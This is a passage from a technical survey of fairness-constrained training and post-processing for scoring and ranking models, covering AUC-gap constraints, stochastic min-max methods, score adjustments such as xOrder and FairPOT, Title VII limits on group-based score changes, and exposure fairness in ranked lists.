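Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, found a smaller difference. They trained small networks to predict income from US census records and limited the gap in average loss between groups. With five marital-status groups in Virginia, a penalty with a well-chosen weight did about as well as three constrained methods. Choosing the weight took preliminary runs, and the penalty method was more sensitive to its weight than the constrained methods were to their settings. They also note that no existing algorithm has guarantees for the general problem, in which the objective and constraints are non-convex, non-smooth and estimated from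 samples.

Their constraints limit a smooth loss rather than a rate, so they have the same problem as other surrogates. In a test on 17,917 people in Oklahoma, divided into white and non-white groups, the method that best met the loss constraint had test-data gaps in selection rates (0.103) and error rates (0.168) no smaller than those of a network trained without constraints (0.098 and 0.155). The best compromise, a method that adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian, reduced the gaps to 0.083 and 0.108 but raised the error from 20.9% to 22.3%.

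## Training on large data without comparing every pair

The computation needed to train on every pair grows quickly with the size of the data set. The Bank data set from the ROC experiments covers 41,188 clients, about 12% of whom took out a term deposit. That gives some 175 million pairs of a subscriber and a non-subscriber, and twice as many clients would give four times as many pairs. A developer can train on a random sample of pairs instead, but members of small groups then seldom appear. Clients under 25 or over 60 make up about 5% of the Bank data. If they subscribe at the average rate, a random batch of 100 clients has a 57% chance of containing no subscriber from this group, in which case it gives no information about how the model ranks those subscribers.

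Small batches also distort a fairness penalty. The average of an absolute value is at least the absolute value of the average, so a penalty on the absolute value of a noisy gap overstates the gap on average. If the true gap between two AUCs is 0.05 and the estimate from one batch has a standard error of 0.1, the average absolute value of the estimated gap is 0.09. Worse, the estimate has the wrong sign in 31% of batches, and in those batches the penalty pushes the gap wider.

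Vogel and colleagues avoided this by dropping the absolute value and multiplying the signed gap by a coefficient. They adjusted the coefficient at fixed intervals during training, using the gap on a small validation set. The multipliers in a Lagrangian serve the same purpose, but neither method removes the computation needed to compare pairs.

### From pairs back to people

With a squared surrogate, the pairs disappear from the objective. Let $s$ be the score of a random positive and $s'$ the score of a random negative. The surrogate loss for the pair is $(1-s+s')^2$, which is zero when the positive scores exactly one point higher. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, and the two scores are independent, so their variances add:

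$$E\big[(1-s+s')^2\big]=(1-m_++m_-)^2+V_++V_-,$$

where $m_+$ and $V_+$ are the mean and variance of the positives' scores, and $m_-$ and $V_-$ are those of the negatives' scores. In the earlier example of a bank with 200 applicants, repayers average 0.6 and defaulters 0.4, and both variances are 0.04. The average loss over all 10,000 pairs is therefore 0.8² + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.72.

This takes one pass over the people, but a batch still can't estimate it without bias, because noise in the batch means inflates the squared term. The remedy is to write each term as a minimum or maximum over one extra variable:

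$$V_+=\min_u E[(s-u)^2],\qquad V_-=\min_v E[(s'-v)^2],$$

$$(1-m_++m_-)^2=\max_\alpha\ \big\{2\alpha(1-m_++m_-)-\alpha^2\big\}.$$

The best $u$ and $v$ are the two means, and the best $\alpha$ is $1-m_++m_-$. Substituting these forms gives

$$\min_{u,v}\max_\alpha\ E\big[(s-u)^2-2\alpha s\big]+E\big[(s'-v)^2+2\alpha s'\big]+2\alpha-\alpha^2 .$$

For fixed $u$, $v$ and $\alpha$, this is an average over individuals. Each positive and each negative contributes a term that depends only on that person's score, as the reductions approach requires.

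In the bank example, $u$ is 0.6, $v$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. A repayer's cost is lowest at a score of 1.4, one point above the defaulters' average score. A defaulter's cost is lowest at −0.4, one point below the repayers' average. Training therefore resembles least-squares regression with targets that move as the model changes. Each step changes the model, $u$ and $v$ to lower the cost, and changes $\alpha$ to raise it.

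The drawback is a cruder loss. A pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a pair it orders wrongly by a margin of 1.

### Putting the fairness constraint in the same form

Ying, Wen and Lyu published this form in 2016 for training without fairness constraints. Yao, Lin and Yang (2023), in *Stochastic Methods for AUC Optimization subject to AUC-based Fairness Constraints*, extended it to limits on the gap between two AUCs. The gap equals the chance that the model orders a pair of the first kind correctly, plus the chance that it orders a pair of the second kind wrongly, minus 1. They replace both chances with squared surrogates. For cross-group parity with slack $\varepsilon$, one of the two constraints is

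$$c\,E_{S_{ab}}\big[(1+d)^2\big]+c\,E_{S_{ba}}\big[(1-d)^2\big]\le 1+\varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is the margin of a pair and $c$ scales the loss. The other constraint swaps the two kinds of pair. The objective contains one average over pairs and each constraint contains two. With three extra variables for each average, the problem has 15 extra variables however large the data set is. (As printed, their lemma omits a factor $c$ on $\alpha^2$ and is exact only for $c=1$, but the proof supplies the missing factor.)

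Training can now process people one at a time in any order, and a pass over the data takes time proportional to the number of people. Rare groups remain a problem because each person's term is divided by the share of the data with the same group and label. The term for a subscriber from the small age group in the Bank data would be multiplied by about 180.

Yao and colleagues guess a target value for the ranking loss, then look for the model that minimises the largest of three numbers: the loss minus the target, and the amount by which the model exceeds each of the two constraints. If the result is well below zero, the target was too easy, and the method lowers it by a fraction of that gap. With high probability, every model the method produces during training satisfies the surrogate constraints, whereas a Lagrangian game can alternate between satisfying and violating them.

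For a linear scoring function, the method comes within $\tau$ of the best solution in a number of steps proportional to $1/\tau^2$, up to logarithmic factors. For neural networks, it is only guaranteed to get close to a point where small changes to the model no longer help, and the bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\tau^6$. Halving $\tau$ therefore multiplies the bound by 64 for neural networks, compared with about 4 for a linear function.

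### How loose the squared constraint is

These guarantees concern the surrogate constraints, which can be far from the true ones. If $c=1$, the left sides of the two constraints add up to at least 4, so one of them is always at least 2. No model can then satisfy both with a slack below 1, the same problem that the hinge had in the proxy-Lagrangian method. Yao and colleagues also tried $c=1/2$, for which the constraint simplifies to

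$$E_{S_{ab}}[d]-E_{S_{ba}}[d]+\tfrac12\Big(E_{S_{ab}}[d^2]+E_{S_{ba}}[d^2]\Big)\le\varepsilon .$$

This limits a difference in average margins, which, unlike AUC, depends on the scale of the scores. The bank's scores give 0.333 + 0.121 = 0.454, so they fail at a slack of 0.05. Dividing every score by ten gives 0.033 + 0.001 and satisfies both constraints. The order of the applicants hasn't changed, so the true gap between the cross-group AUCs is still 0.326.

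The objective discourages such shrinking because it pushes margins toward 1, but a small slack still forces the scores close together. For each slack, Yao and colleagues guard against the mismatch by keeping the saved model with the best validation AUC among those that satisfy the true constraint.

They tested linear models and a network with ten hidden units on Adult, Bank and 11,757 COMPAS records, with batches of 100 and five runs each. The constraints were pairwise statistical parity, cross-group parity and within-group parity. Their method gave better trade-offs than the proxy-Lagrangian, a correlation penalty and transforming the finished scores, except at small slacks, where it lost more AUC for the same fairness on the Bank data. They attribute this to the gap between the surrogate and the true constraint, which forced them to set a very small slack in the surrogate problem.

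### Raising the lowest of the four AUCs

Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax AUC Fairness*, drop the constraint and maximise the lowest of the two within-group and two cross-group AUCs. They argue that it isn't enough for the two within-group AUCs to equal each other and the two cross-group AUCs to equal each other. Suppose an employer's model ranks a qualified woman above an unqualified woman 80% of the time, and likewise for men, but ranks a qualified candidate above an unqualified one of the other sex only 60% of the time, whether the qualified candidate is a woman or a man. Both equalities hold, yet a qualified woman is much less likely to be ranked above an unqualified man than above an unqualified woman.

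The method is a game over the four kinds of pair, with a logistic loss:

1. Each kind of pair starts with a weight equal to its share of all pairs.
2. A stratified sampler draws a batch with people from every combination of group and label, so no kind of pair is missing.
3. The model takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.
4. The weight of each kind is multiplied by the exponential of its loss, times a step size, and the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

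For example, the bank's lowest AUC, 0.5625, is for pairs of a repayer from b and a defaulter from a, which make up 16% of all pairs. With the share of misordered pairs as the loss and a step size of 1, one update raises the weight on these pairs from 0.16 to 0.19 and lowers the weight on the easiest pairs from 0.36 to 0.31.

Training still compares people, but only within a batch. A batch with 32 people from each combination has 1,024 pairs of each kind, whatever the size of the data set. Because the weights multiply the losses directly, a batch gives an unbiased estimate of both the loss and its gradient. The proof of convergence covers neural networks with smooth losses, but its bound on the number of steps grows as $1/\tau^8$. Halving $\tau$ multiplies the bound by 256, so it gives little indication of how long training takes in practice.

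Yang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on four data sets (Adult, Bank, Compas and Default), with 25 runs each. Default has 30,000 credit customers, and the model predicts who will miss next month's payment. The table compares their method with a penalty on the cross-group gap, following Vogel and colleagues. The ratio is the lowest of the four AUCs divided by the highest.

| Data set | Worst-case training: AUC | Ratio | Cross-group penalty: AUC | Ratio |
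|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.901 | 0.953 | 0.894 | 0.950 |
| Bank | 0.907 | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.836 |
| Compas | 0.741 | 0.961 | 0.738 | 0.939 |
| Default | 0.767 | 0.968 | 0.763 | 0.952 |

Worst-case training had the better ratio on all four data sets and the better AUC on three. The differences in the ratio are about as large as the variation between training runs, so a single run might not show them. Forcing all four AUCs to be equal gave similar ratios but lowered the overall AUC much more.

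Yang and colleagues use both within-group and cross-group AUCs, and their results on Adult show why. Raising only the within-group AUCs helped the cross-group ones a little. Raising only the cross-group AUCs nearly closed the cross-group gap but did not reliably help the within-group ones.

They also argue that the worst-case goal doesn't conflict with a high overall AUC, since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the four. On Compas and Default, their method beat plain AUC training, but it started from the plainly trained model and so had extra training. The argument fails when raising one AUC lowers another. For example, of the bank's two scoring functions, worst-case training would select the one that adds 0.2 to b's scores, which raises the lowest AUC but lowers the overall AUC.

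### Penalties for many constraints at once

ROC-based constraints compare the groups' error rates at chosen points. These rates are averages over people, so estimating them doesn't require pairs. Training is difficult because there are many constraints, and each needs its own estimate from every batch. A natural penalty is the hinge $\rho\max(0,g)$, where $g$ is the amount by which a constraint is exceeded and $\rho$ is a fixed weight. If $\rho$ is large enough, minimising the penalised loss satisfies the constraints. However, the penalty applies only when $g$ is positive, and estimates of $g$ from noisy batches often have the wrong sign.

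*Stochastic Momentum Methods for Non-smooth Non-Convex Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods to address this. ("Compositional" refers to a function, here the hinge, applied to an average.) The first keeps a running estimate of each violation, mixing a little of the new batch's value into the old estimate and correcting for the latest change to the model. Suppose the new batch gets a weight of 0.1 and the model changes slowly. A standard error of 0.1 per batch then shrinks to about 0.023, and the estimate of a true violation of 0.05 has the wrong sign about 1.5% of the time instead of 31%.

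The second technique smooths the kink in the hinge penalty. The penalty's slope rises in proportion to the violation until the violation reaches the precision $\tau$, then stays at $\rho$. With $\tau=0.01$, a violation of 0.004 gives a slope of $0.4\rho$. The squared hinge is a common alternative, but its slope shrinks to zero with the violation, so it leaves some violation unless its weight grows without limit.

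These changes improve the bound on the number of steps from $1/\tau^6$ to $1/\tau^5$, so halving $\tau$ multiplies the bound by 32 instead of 64. The methods also work with momentum and Adam, the usual optimisers for neural networks. An earlier hinge method from the same group worked only with plain gradient steps, and it failed to train a Transformer in another of the group's experiments.

Chen and colleagues maximised AUC on Adult and COMPAS under 14 constraints, which limited the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates at seven thresholds to 0.005. On both data sets, their method reached a higher AUC than three earlier methods with similar constraint violations. They report these results only as training curves, which don't show whether the constraints hold for new people. A limit of 0.005 is also hard to verify, because with 1,000 people per group and rates near 50%, chance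 alone moves the measured gap by about 0.022.

### Constrained training in the 2025 benchmark

Chen and colleagues assume in their theory that the loss and constraints are weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough multiple of a squared distance makes them convex. Networks with the widely used ReLU units generally aren't weakly convex. Kliachkin and colleagues trained such networks in a benchmark that shows how constrained methods fail in practice. The benchmark limits gaps in average loss, which is easier than limiting gaps in AUC because it doesn't require comparing pairs of examples.

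For the Oklahoma income data, each method was tuned on a validation set, with five 30-second runs per setting. An untrained network had a loss of about 0.7.

| Method and setting | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| Penalty, weight 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| Penalty, weight 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| Penalty, weight 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.445 | 0.007 |
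| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 | 0.015 |
| Switching, fixed steps | 0.567 | 0.003 |
| Switching, shrinking constraint steps | 0.409 | 0.025 |

The switching method takes a step on the constraint when a batch violates it and a step on the loss otherwise. Kliachkin and colleagues found no setting that both removed the violation and kept the loss low. When the constraint steps were large enough to remove the violation, the loss was at least 0.626, not far below that of an untrained network. When those steps shrank over time, the loss was almost as low as without a constraint, but the violation was no smaller.

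Stochastic Ghost solves several small optimisation problems per step, on batches of random size. It has the most hyperparameters to tune and gave noisy results, with average violations between 0.014 and 0.085 across 19 settings. Raising the penalty's weight from 2 to 3 cut the violation by two thirds but raised the loss by more than a quarter. A weight of 4 left the network almost untrained.

The augmented Lagrangian (the Lagrangian plus a quadratic penalty) kept both numbers fairly low, but its violation varied between runs by about as much as its average. Kliachkin and colleagues also tested a smoothed version, but the theory behind it covers only linear constraints, and a network's constraints are not linear.

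### What the rarest group does to the guarantee

Vogel and colleagues proved how well a scoring function trained under a fairness penalty does on new data. Let $L(s)$ be the AUC of a scoring function $s$ minus $\lambda$ times the gap between the two within-group AUCs. Let $s^*$ be the best function in the class, $\hat s$ the one that does best on a sample of $n$ people, and $q$ a lower bound on the share of every combination of group and label. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

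$$q^2\big[L(s^*)-L(\hat s)\big]\le C\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\Big(4\lambda+\frac12\Big)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(13/\delta)}{n-1}}\,\big(4\lambda+(4\lambda+2)q\big)+O\Big(\frac1n\Big),$$

where $V$ measures how flexible the class is and $C$ is a constant. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, as in ordinary classification, but dividing by $q^2$ makes it much larger when one combination is rare.

The square arises because a within-group AUC averages over pairs. It is the share of all pairs that consist of a positive and a negative from the group in the right order, divided by the share that consist of a positive and a negative from the group in any order. The second share can be as small as about $q^2$, and dividing by it magnifies any sampling error. The factor $1/q^2$ would be 16 if each of the four combinations of group and label had a share of 25%. It is about 32,000 with the estimated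 share for the small age group's subscribers in the Bank data.

By this bound, a combination ten times rarer needs about 10,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. The bound is very pessimistic. With $\lambda=1$, a rarest share of 5% and a million people, its second term alone allows a shortfall of about 4 at 95% confidence, although the shortfall can never exceed 2. For a single fixed model, a combination ten times rarer needs only about ten times as much data, because the chance error in an AUC depends mainly on the number of people in the smaller class.

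Vogel and colleagues proved a similar bound for ROC-based constraints, in which the penalties contribute only a factor of $1/q$. The factor is smaller because each of these constraints averages over either the positives or the negatives of one group, who make up at least a share $q$ of the data, while a within-group AUC compares the group's positives with its negatives. The bound's constant also grows with the total weight of the penalties and with how unevenly the scores are spread.

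Stratified batches don't change this, because they include members of the rarest combination at every step but always draw them from the same people. If the small age group in the Bank data subscribed at the average rate, it would have about 230 subscribers, with about 140 of them in the training set after Yang and colleagues' split. A flexible network can learn to rank those 140 correctly without ranking other subscribers of their age any better.

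## Adjusting scores after training

A developer who can't retrain a finished model can still change its scores, but applying a strictly increasing function $h$ to every score in group b doesn't change b's within-group AUC. For two members of b with scores $s$ and $s'$, $h(s)>h(s')$ exactly when $s>s'$, so every pair inside b keeps its order. The order of a pair with one person from each group can change, because members of a keep their old scores.

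Adjusting scores in this way can therefore close a gap between the two cross-group AUCs, but it can't improve poor ordering within a group. If the within-group AUC is 0.8 in group a and 0.6 in group b, both stay the same.

In the example of the bank with 200 applicants, both within-group AUCs are 0.708, and the overall AUC is 0.34 + 0.36 × $A_{ab}$ + 0.16 × $A_{ba}$. $A_{ab}$ is the chance that a repayer from a outscores a defaulter from b, and $A_{ba}$ is the chance that a repayer from b outscores a defaulter from a. An increasing adjustment to a group's scores can change only $A_{ab}$ and $A_{ba}$.

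### Stretching one group's scores

Kallus and Zhou passed one group's scores through a logistic curve, $h(x)=1/(1+e^{-(\alpha x-2)})$, and searched for the $\alpha$ between 0 and 5 that minimized the cross-group gap. Besides the data sets covered earlier, they used the Framingham heart study, where the model predicts whether each of 4,658 people will develop coronary heart disease within ten years and the groups are men and women.

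| Data | $\alpha$ | Cross-group AUCs before | After | Overall AUC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4.70 | 0.604, 0.813 | 0.724, 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.730 |
| Framingham | 3.20 | 0.795, 0.737 | 0.761, 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.772 |
| German credit | 4.71 | 0.708, 0.802 | 0.753, 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Adult | 4.43 | 0.865, 0.944 | 0.895, 0.898 | 0.905 | 0.902 |

The gaps nearly disappear, and overall AUC falls by at most two points. On COMPAS, where a high score means a low risk of reoffending, the curve raises a Black defendant's score from 0.50 to 0.59. That defendant then ranks equally with a white defendant whose estimated chance of not reoffending is nine percentage points higher. Kallus and Zhou used this adjustment to illustrate how much distortion equal cross-group AUCs require, and doubted that adjustment is the right approach for risk scores.

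They also analyzed a different adjustment, which achieves equal opportunity at every threshold by giving b's positives the same score distribution as a's positives. Positives from either group are then equally likely to outscore a given negative, so the chance that a positive from a outscores a negative from b equals b's within-group AUC. Likewise, the chance that a positive from b outscores a negative from a equals a's within-group AUC. The remaining cross-group gap is the difference between the two within-group AUCs, which for their COMPAS model would be 0.036, down from 0.209. A developer can therefore have both equal opportunity at every threshold and equal cross-group AUCs only if the within-group AUCs are already equal.

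### Merging two sorted lists

The logistic search looks only at the gap, although many orderings with the same gap differ in AUC. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* illustrates this with nine people whose original order has a cross-group gap of 0.75. Two reorderings both bring the gap to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83. The paper's method, xOrder, looks for the ordering that maximises AUC minus $\lambda$ times the absolute gap. It needs labelled data and works as follows:

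1. Sort each group by score. These two orders stay fixed, so the only question is how to merge them.
2. Set up a grid in which cell $(i,j)$ holds a merged list of the top $i$ people from a and the top $j$ from b.
3. Fill each cell by comparing two candidates. One takes the list in cell $(i-1,j)$ and adds a's next person at the bottom. The other takes the list in cell $(i,j-1)$ and adds b's next person. Keep the list with the higher objective, counting everyone not yet placed as below everyone already placed.
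4. Read the merged list from the last cell.

The bank's two groups of 100 people give a grid of 10,201 cells. Doubling the size of each group would roughly quadruple the number of cells.

The method finds the best possible merge when $\lambda=0$, and for any $\lambda$ if the penalty applies to the signed gap instead of its absolute value. With the absolute value, it may miss the best merge because it can discard a partial list that strongly favours a before later placements that favour b balance it. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the gap on the training data falls to at most $1/n$, where $n$ is the smaller of the number of a's positives and the number of b's negatives. For the bank, this limit is 1/60, or 0.017.

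The merged list covers only people in the training data, so xOrder turns it into new scores for group b. If two members of b are ranked between members of a who score 0.8 and 0.5, they get 0.7 and 0.6. A new applicant from b gets a score by interpolation. For example, if training scores of 0.8 and 0.5 became 0.7 and 0.4, a new score of 0.6 becomes 0.5. The result is again an increasing transformation of b's scores, but it can bend at every training score, whereas the logistic curve has one parameter.

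The experiments used COMPAS, Adult, Framingham and two collections of intensive-care records, with ten runs per setting. For a linear model, the logistic curve cut the cross-group gap from 0.11 to 0.02 on Adult and from 0.21 to 0.03 on COMPAS. xOrder achieved similar gaps with less damage to the ranking. On Adult, one of the two cross-group AUCs was 0.896 with xOrder and 0.879 with the logistic curve. With RankBoost as the base model, the logistic curve left larger gaps than xOrder on both data sets. Scores on the training data were distributed differently from scores on new people, so a curve fitted to the training scores did not suit the new ones.

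The merge can be learned from a sample, which makes its quadratic complexity less of a problem. On a larger set of 127,564 intensive-care records, learning it from 2,000 people taken at equal intervals from the sorted list gave about the same results as using everyone. For more than two groups, an exact merge would need one grid dimension per group, so the method merges groups one at a time. With three groups, there may also be no single advantaged group to use as the reference, because members of a can outrank members of b more often than not, while b's outrank c's and c's outrank a's.

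### Moving only part of a group

*FairPOT* replaces the search over orderings with optimal transport, which turns one distribution of scores into another with the least total movement. For scores on a line this means matching ranks, so someone a tenth of the way down b's list gets the score found a tenth of the way down a's list. The best fair regression also matches ranks, but it moves both groups to a shared average distribution. FairPOT leaves a's scores unchanged and moves only a share $\lambda$ of b's, starting from the highest. The reasoning is that the gap usually arises because b's positives rank too low, and since the positives are unknown when the model is in use, b's highest scorers are the best guess.

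Applied to the bank, where a's scores are 0.8 and 0.4 and b's are 0.6 and 0.2, the method gives these results:

| Share of b moved | a's repayers over b's defaulters | b's repayers over a's defaulters | Gap | Overall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.889 | 0.5625 | 0.326 | 0.750 |
| Half | 0.778 | 0.656 | 0.122 | 0.725 |
| Three quarters | 0.722 | 0.703 | 0.019 | 0.7125 |
| All | 0.667 | 0.750 | −0.083 | 0.700 |

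Moving everyone adds 0.2 to every score in b, the change that overshot in the section on AUC. In the third row, a random half of the applicants at 0.2 move to 0.4. Within-group AUC is 0.708 in every row because all the moves are upward. If a's top scores were lower than b's, the moved people could end up below members of b who stayed put, which would change the order within b.

The paper tested FairPOT on 3,000 synthetic cases, 45,211 bank clients grouped by age, 7,214 COMPAS records grouped by sex, and 43,945 clinical records used to predict an autism diagnosis. The base model was XGBoost, a widely used form of boosted decision trees. FairPOT had a higher AUC than xOrder and the logistic curve at every level of the gap on the first three data sets, and over most of the range on the autism data. The results are plotted curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

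FairPOT was also faster than xOrder, taking six minutes against 35 on the autism data and 54 seconds against 277 on the bank data. It is still slower than it needs to be, because it computes a transport cost for every pair of people from different groups and solves a general transport problem, when sorting the two lists gives the same plan. Another method in the comparison, which also matches ranks, took under 0.3 seconds on both datasets.

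In the COMPAS experiment, a high score means a high risk of reoffending, so it matters which way an adjustment moves scores. The paper treats women as the disadvantaged group and moves their scores towards men's. Men in the data reoffend more often (47.3% against 35.7%) and so tend to score higher, which means the adjustment would mostly raise women's risk scores. This makes the model better at ranking women who reoffend above men who don't, but few women would see higher risk scores as a remedy.

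The partial-AUC version takes the top share $\alpha$ of all scores, splits it by group, and applies the same procedure inside it. The experiments set $\alpha$ to 0.1 for autism and 0.3 elsewhere. On three of the four data sets, almost the whole curve improved on the original XGBoost model in both partial AUC and the partial gap. But before moving any scores, the researchers trained a neural network to maximise partial AUC, with the XGBoost scores as an extra input. On the autism data, that training alone raised partial AUC from 0.633 to 0.749, so most of the accuracy gain came from the training there, at least. The method also reorders a shortlist without changing who is on it. The top quarter of the bank's applicants all belong to group a, so FairPOT would have nobody to move among them.

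Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues instead control the strength of the adjustment by moving every score the same fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the best fair regression's prediction. They proved that the gap in a rate such as the true positive rate, averaged over all thresholds, is a convex function of $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the best value. Although the scores change smoothly with $\lambda$, the ranking can change abruptly. In the bank example, a's score of 0.8 and b's score of 0.6 both move towards 0.7, but the ranking stays the same until $\lambda$ reaches 1, when the cross-group gap jumps from 0.326 to −0.083.

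### The best possible fair score

Vogel and colleagues noted that researchers had derived formulas for the best fair model in classification and regression, and left the same problem for scoring functions to future work. For cross-group parity, that problem can be solved with a short argument when the score may use group membership.

Put a price $\mu$ on the gap and maximise $\mathrm{AUC}-\mu(A_{ab}-A_{ba})$. Each pair of people then has a weight that depends on their groups. *Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025), which does not concern fairness, uses a general rule for such problems: rank $x$ above $x'$ whenever the expected reward for that order is higher than for the reverse. Let $\eta$ be a person's true probability of a positive label, and let $W_{ij}$ be the share of pairs with a positive from $i$ and a negative from $j$. Within a group, the rule ranks people by $\eta$. Across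 groups, it multiplies the odds $\eta/(1-\eta)$ of everyone in b by

$$m=\frac{1+\mu/W_{ba}}{1-\mu/W_{ab}}$$

and then ranks people by their odds.

For the bank, the right penalty weight is 0.122, which gives $m=8/3$. Multiplying by $m$ raises the odds of an applicant in b with a probability of 0.6 from 1.5 to 4, the same as those of an applicant in a at 0.8. Likewise, an applicant in b at 0.2 ties with one in a at 0.4. The gap then depends on how the bank breaks these ties. If it ranks the applicant from a higher in 60% of them, parity holds and the AUC is 0.710. No other score based on the same information can satisfy parity with a higher AUC, because the rule maximises the penalised AUC and a score with no gap has no penalty.

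A developer who wants equal cross-group AUCs and has good probability estimates therefore needs only one parameter, a constant added to group b's log-odds. More flexible methods such as xOrder can still help when the estimates are poor.

No such formula follows for parity between within-group AUCs. If the model ranks people within group a more accurately than people within group b, a small penalty on the gap doesn't change the preferred order within a. A penalty large enough to reverse that order creates a cycle, because the riskier members of a should then rank above the safer ones, while comparisons with members of b still favour the safer ones.

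The remaining option is to make the ranking in group $a$ worse by adding randomness. *FROC* (Vummintala, Das and Gujar, 2024) studies how to do so with the least loss of performance. It requires that, at every threshold, the gap between groups in false positive rate plus the gap in true positive rate be at most $\varepsilon$. Adjusting the scores can't raise a group's ROC curve, but randomness can lower it. For example, if a threshold accepts 50% of positives and 10% of negatives, rejecting a random fifth of those accepted reduces the rates to 40% and 8%.

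Their algorithm samples both groups' curves at a fixed set of thresholds. It leaves the lower curve alone and moves each point on the higher curve just far enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of its counterpart. They proved that this loses the least AUC of any such adjustment if the curves are piecewise linear and the sampled points on the two curves are suitably interleaved. The theory only partly answers the question Vogel and colleagues raised, because it takes the original score as given and assumes that one curve lies above the other wherever anyone would set a threshold.

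On Adult, the two curves differed by at most 0.08, with women's above men's. Bringing them within 0.05 of each other reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%, and the reduction was at most 2% across all the experiments. The method narrows the gap by making predictions worse for women, with no benefit to men. Training that maximises the lowest group's AUC would never require this.

Ranked lists are harder, because even the best score may not be enough. Singh and Kash (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, constructed cases in which no scoring function, deterministic or randomized, achieves every optimal trade-off between fairness and usefulness.

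### Using the group at prediction time

Every adjustment in this section requires each person's group as an input when producing a score. In the US, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, at 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores, or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer who raised the log-odds of all female applicants by a constant would be adjusting scores by sex, regardless of the size of the constant or the reason for it. The ban on different cutoff scores also covers separate thresholds for each group, which are the optimal rule in fair classification.

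The provision does not cover a hospital's triage score or a court's risk score, though other rules may still restrict the use of group membership there. Kallus and Zhou point out that their metric compares groups at a shared threshold, which decision makers usually have to use where the law regulates disparate treatment (different treatment because of group membership).

One technical reply is to adjust scores without using the group, but applying a single increasing function to everyone's scores keeps their order, so no AUC changes. Without the group, a developer has to use the features again, which in practice means retraining. Vogel and colleagues train a scoring function that takes only a person's features, and they use group labels only in the training constraints. Two applicants with the same features therefore get the same score, whatever their groups. Training can also change the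 order within each group, so it can improve a badly ordered group, which an increasing adjustment can't do.

At the same level of fairness, the best group-blind score can't beat the best score that may use the group, as in regression. The formula for the best score also no longer applies, because each set of features now represents a mixture of groups. The preferred orders of pairs can then form cycles, even for cross-group parity.

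Hiding the group does not remove its influence either. As in classification without the group, a constrained model can still give higher scores for features that are more common in group b. An employer who uses such a model has not altered anyone's result by sex, which is what the provision on test scores describes. But the employer did choose the weights after considering each sex's results, and whether Title VII's general ban on discrimination allows that is a separate legal question that the algorithm's properties cannot settle.

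## Ranked lists and constraints on exposure

Suppose a search engine shows ten results for a query and only one is relevant. Moving that result from tenth place to ninth raises the list's AUC by 1/9, and so does moving it from second to first. The move to first place helps users far more, because attention falls with position. AUC also evaluates a single ordering of all items, while a search engine makes a separate list for every query. A developer can restrict the comparison to results for the same query, but each pair still counts equally wherever it sits in the list.

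The usual measure for ranked lists is discounted cumulative gain (DCG). It gives position $j$ an attention weight $v_j$ and adds up relevance times weight:

$$\mathrm{DCG}=\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{rel}(\text{item at position } j),\qquad v_j=\frac{1}{\log_2(1+j)}.$$

Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) multiplies each item's relevance, the chance that a user who makes the query finds it relevant, by a weight of 1/log₂(k + 1) for position k, and adds up the results. The first six weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. If only one result is relevant, moving it from second place to first adds 0.37 to DCG, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds 0.012. DCG@10 counts only the first ten positions, and NDCG divides DCG by its best possible value, so that a perfect list scores 1. The logarithmic weights are a convention, and a company can instead use the share of its users who examine each position,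 which it can measure by tracking their eyes or by swapping results.

The weights also describe each item's exposure, which is the attention it is expected to receive because of its position. *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), a survey of definitions, measures group unfairness as the difference between two groups' average exposure.

### Equal exposure for six applicants

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of a website that ranks six job applicants for employers. The three men have relevance 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three women have 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. Sorting by relevance maximises DCG and puts the men in the top three places. The men's average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less (the paper gives 30%, which doesn't fit its own exposure weights). The average difference in relevance is only 0.03, and it could arise because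 3% of employers are biased against women.

To find a fairer ranking, a program could search through every order, but ten items already have 3.6 million orders. Singh and Joachims use probabilistic rankings instead, which draw a list at random. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that item $i$ lands in position $j$. Every item has to go somewhere and every position has to hold something, so each row and each column of this matrix sums to 1. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic. With $u_i$ for relevance, expected DCG and the gap in average exposure are

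$$\sum_{i,j}u_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i,j}f_i\,P_{ij}\,v_j,$$

where $f_i$ is one over the group's size for men and minus one over the group's size for women. Both are linear in $P$, so maximising DCG subject to a gap of zero is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. Six applicants need 36 variables instead of 720 orders.

The solution is a doubly stochastic matrix of probabilities, but users need actual lists. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that every such matrix is a mixture of ordinary lists. To find the lists, a program picks one in which every placement has positive probability, subtracts as much of it as the matrix allows, and repeats until nothing is left. For $N$ items, $(N-1)^2+1$ lists are always enough.

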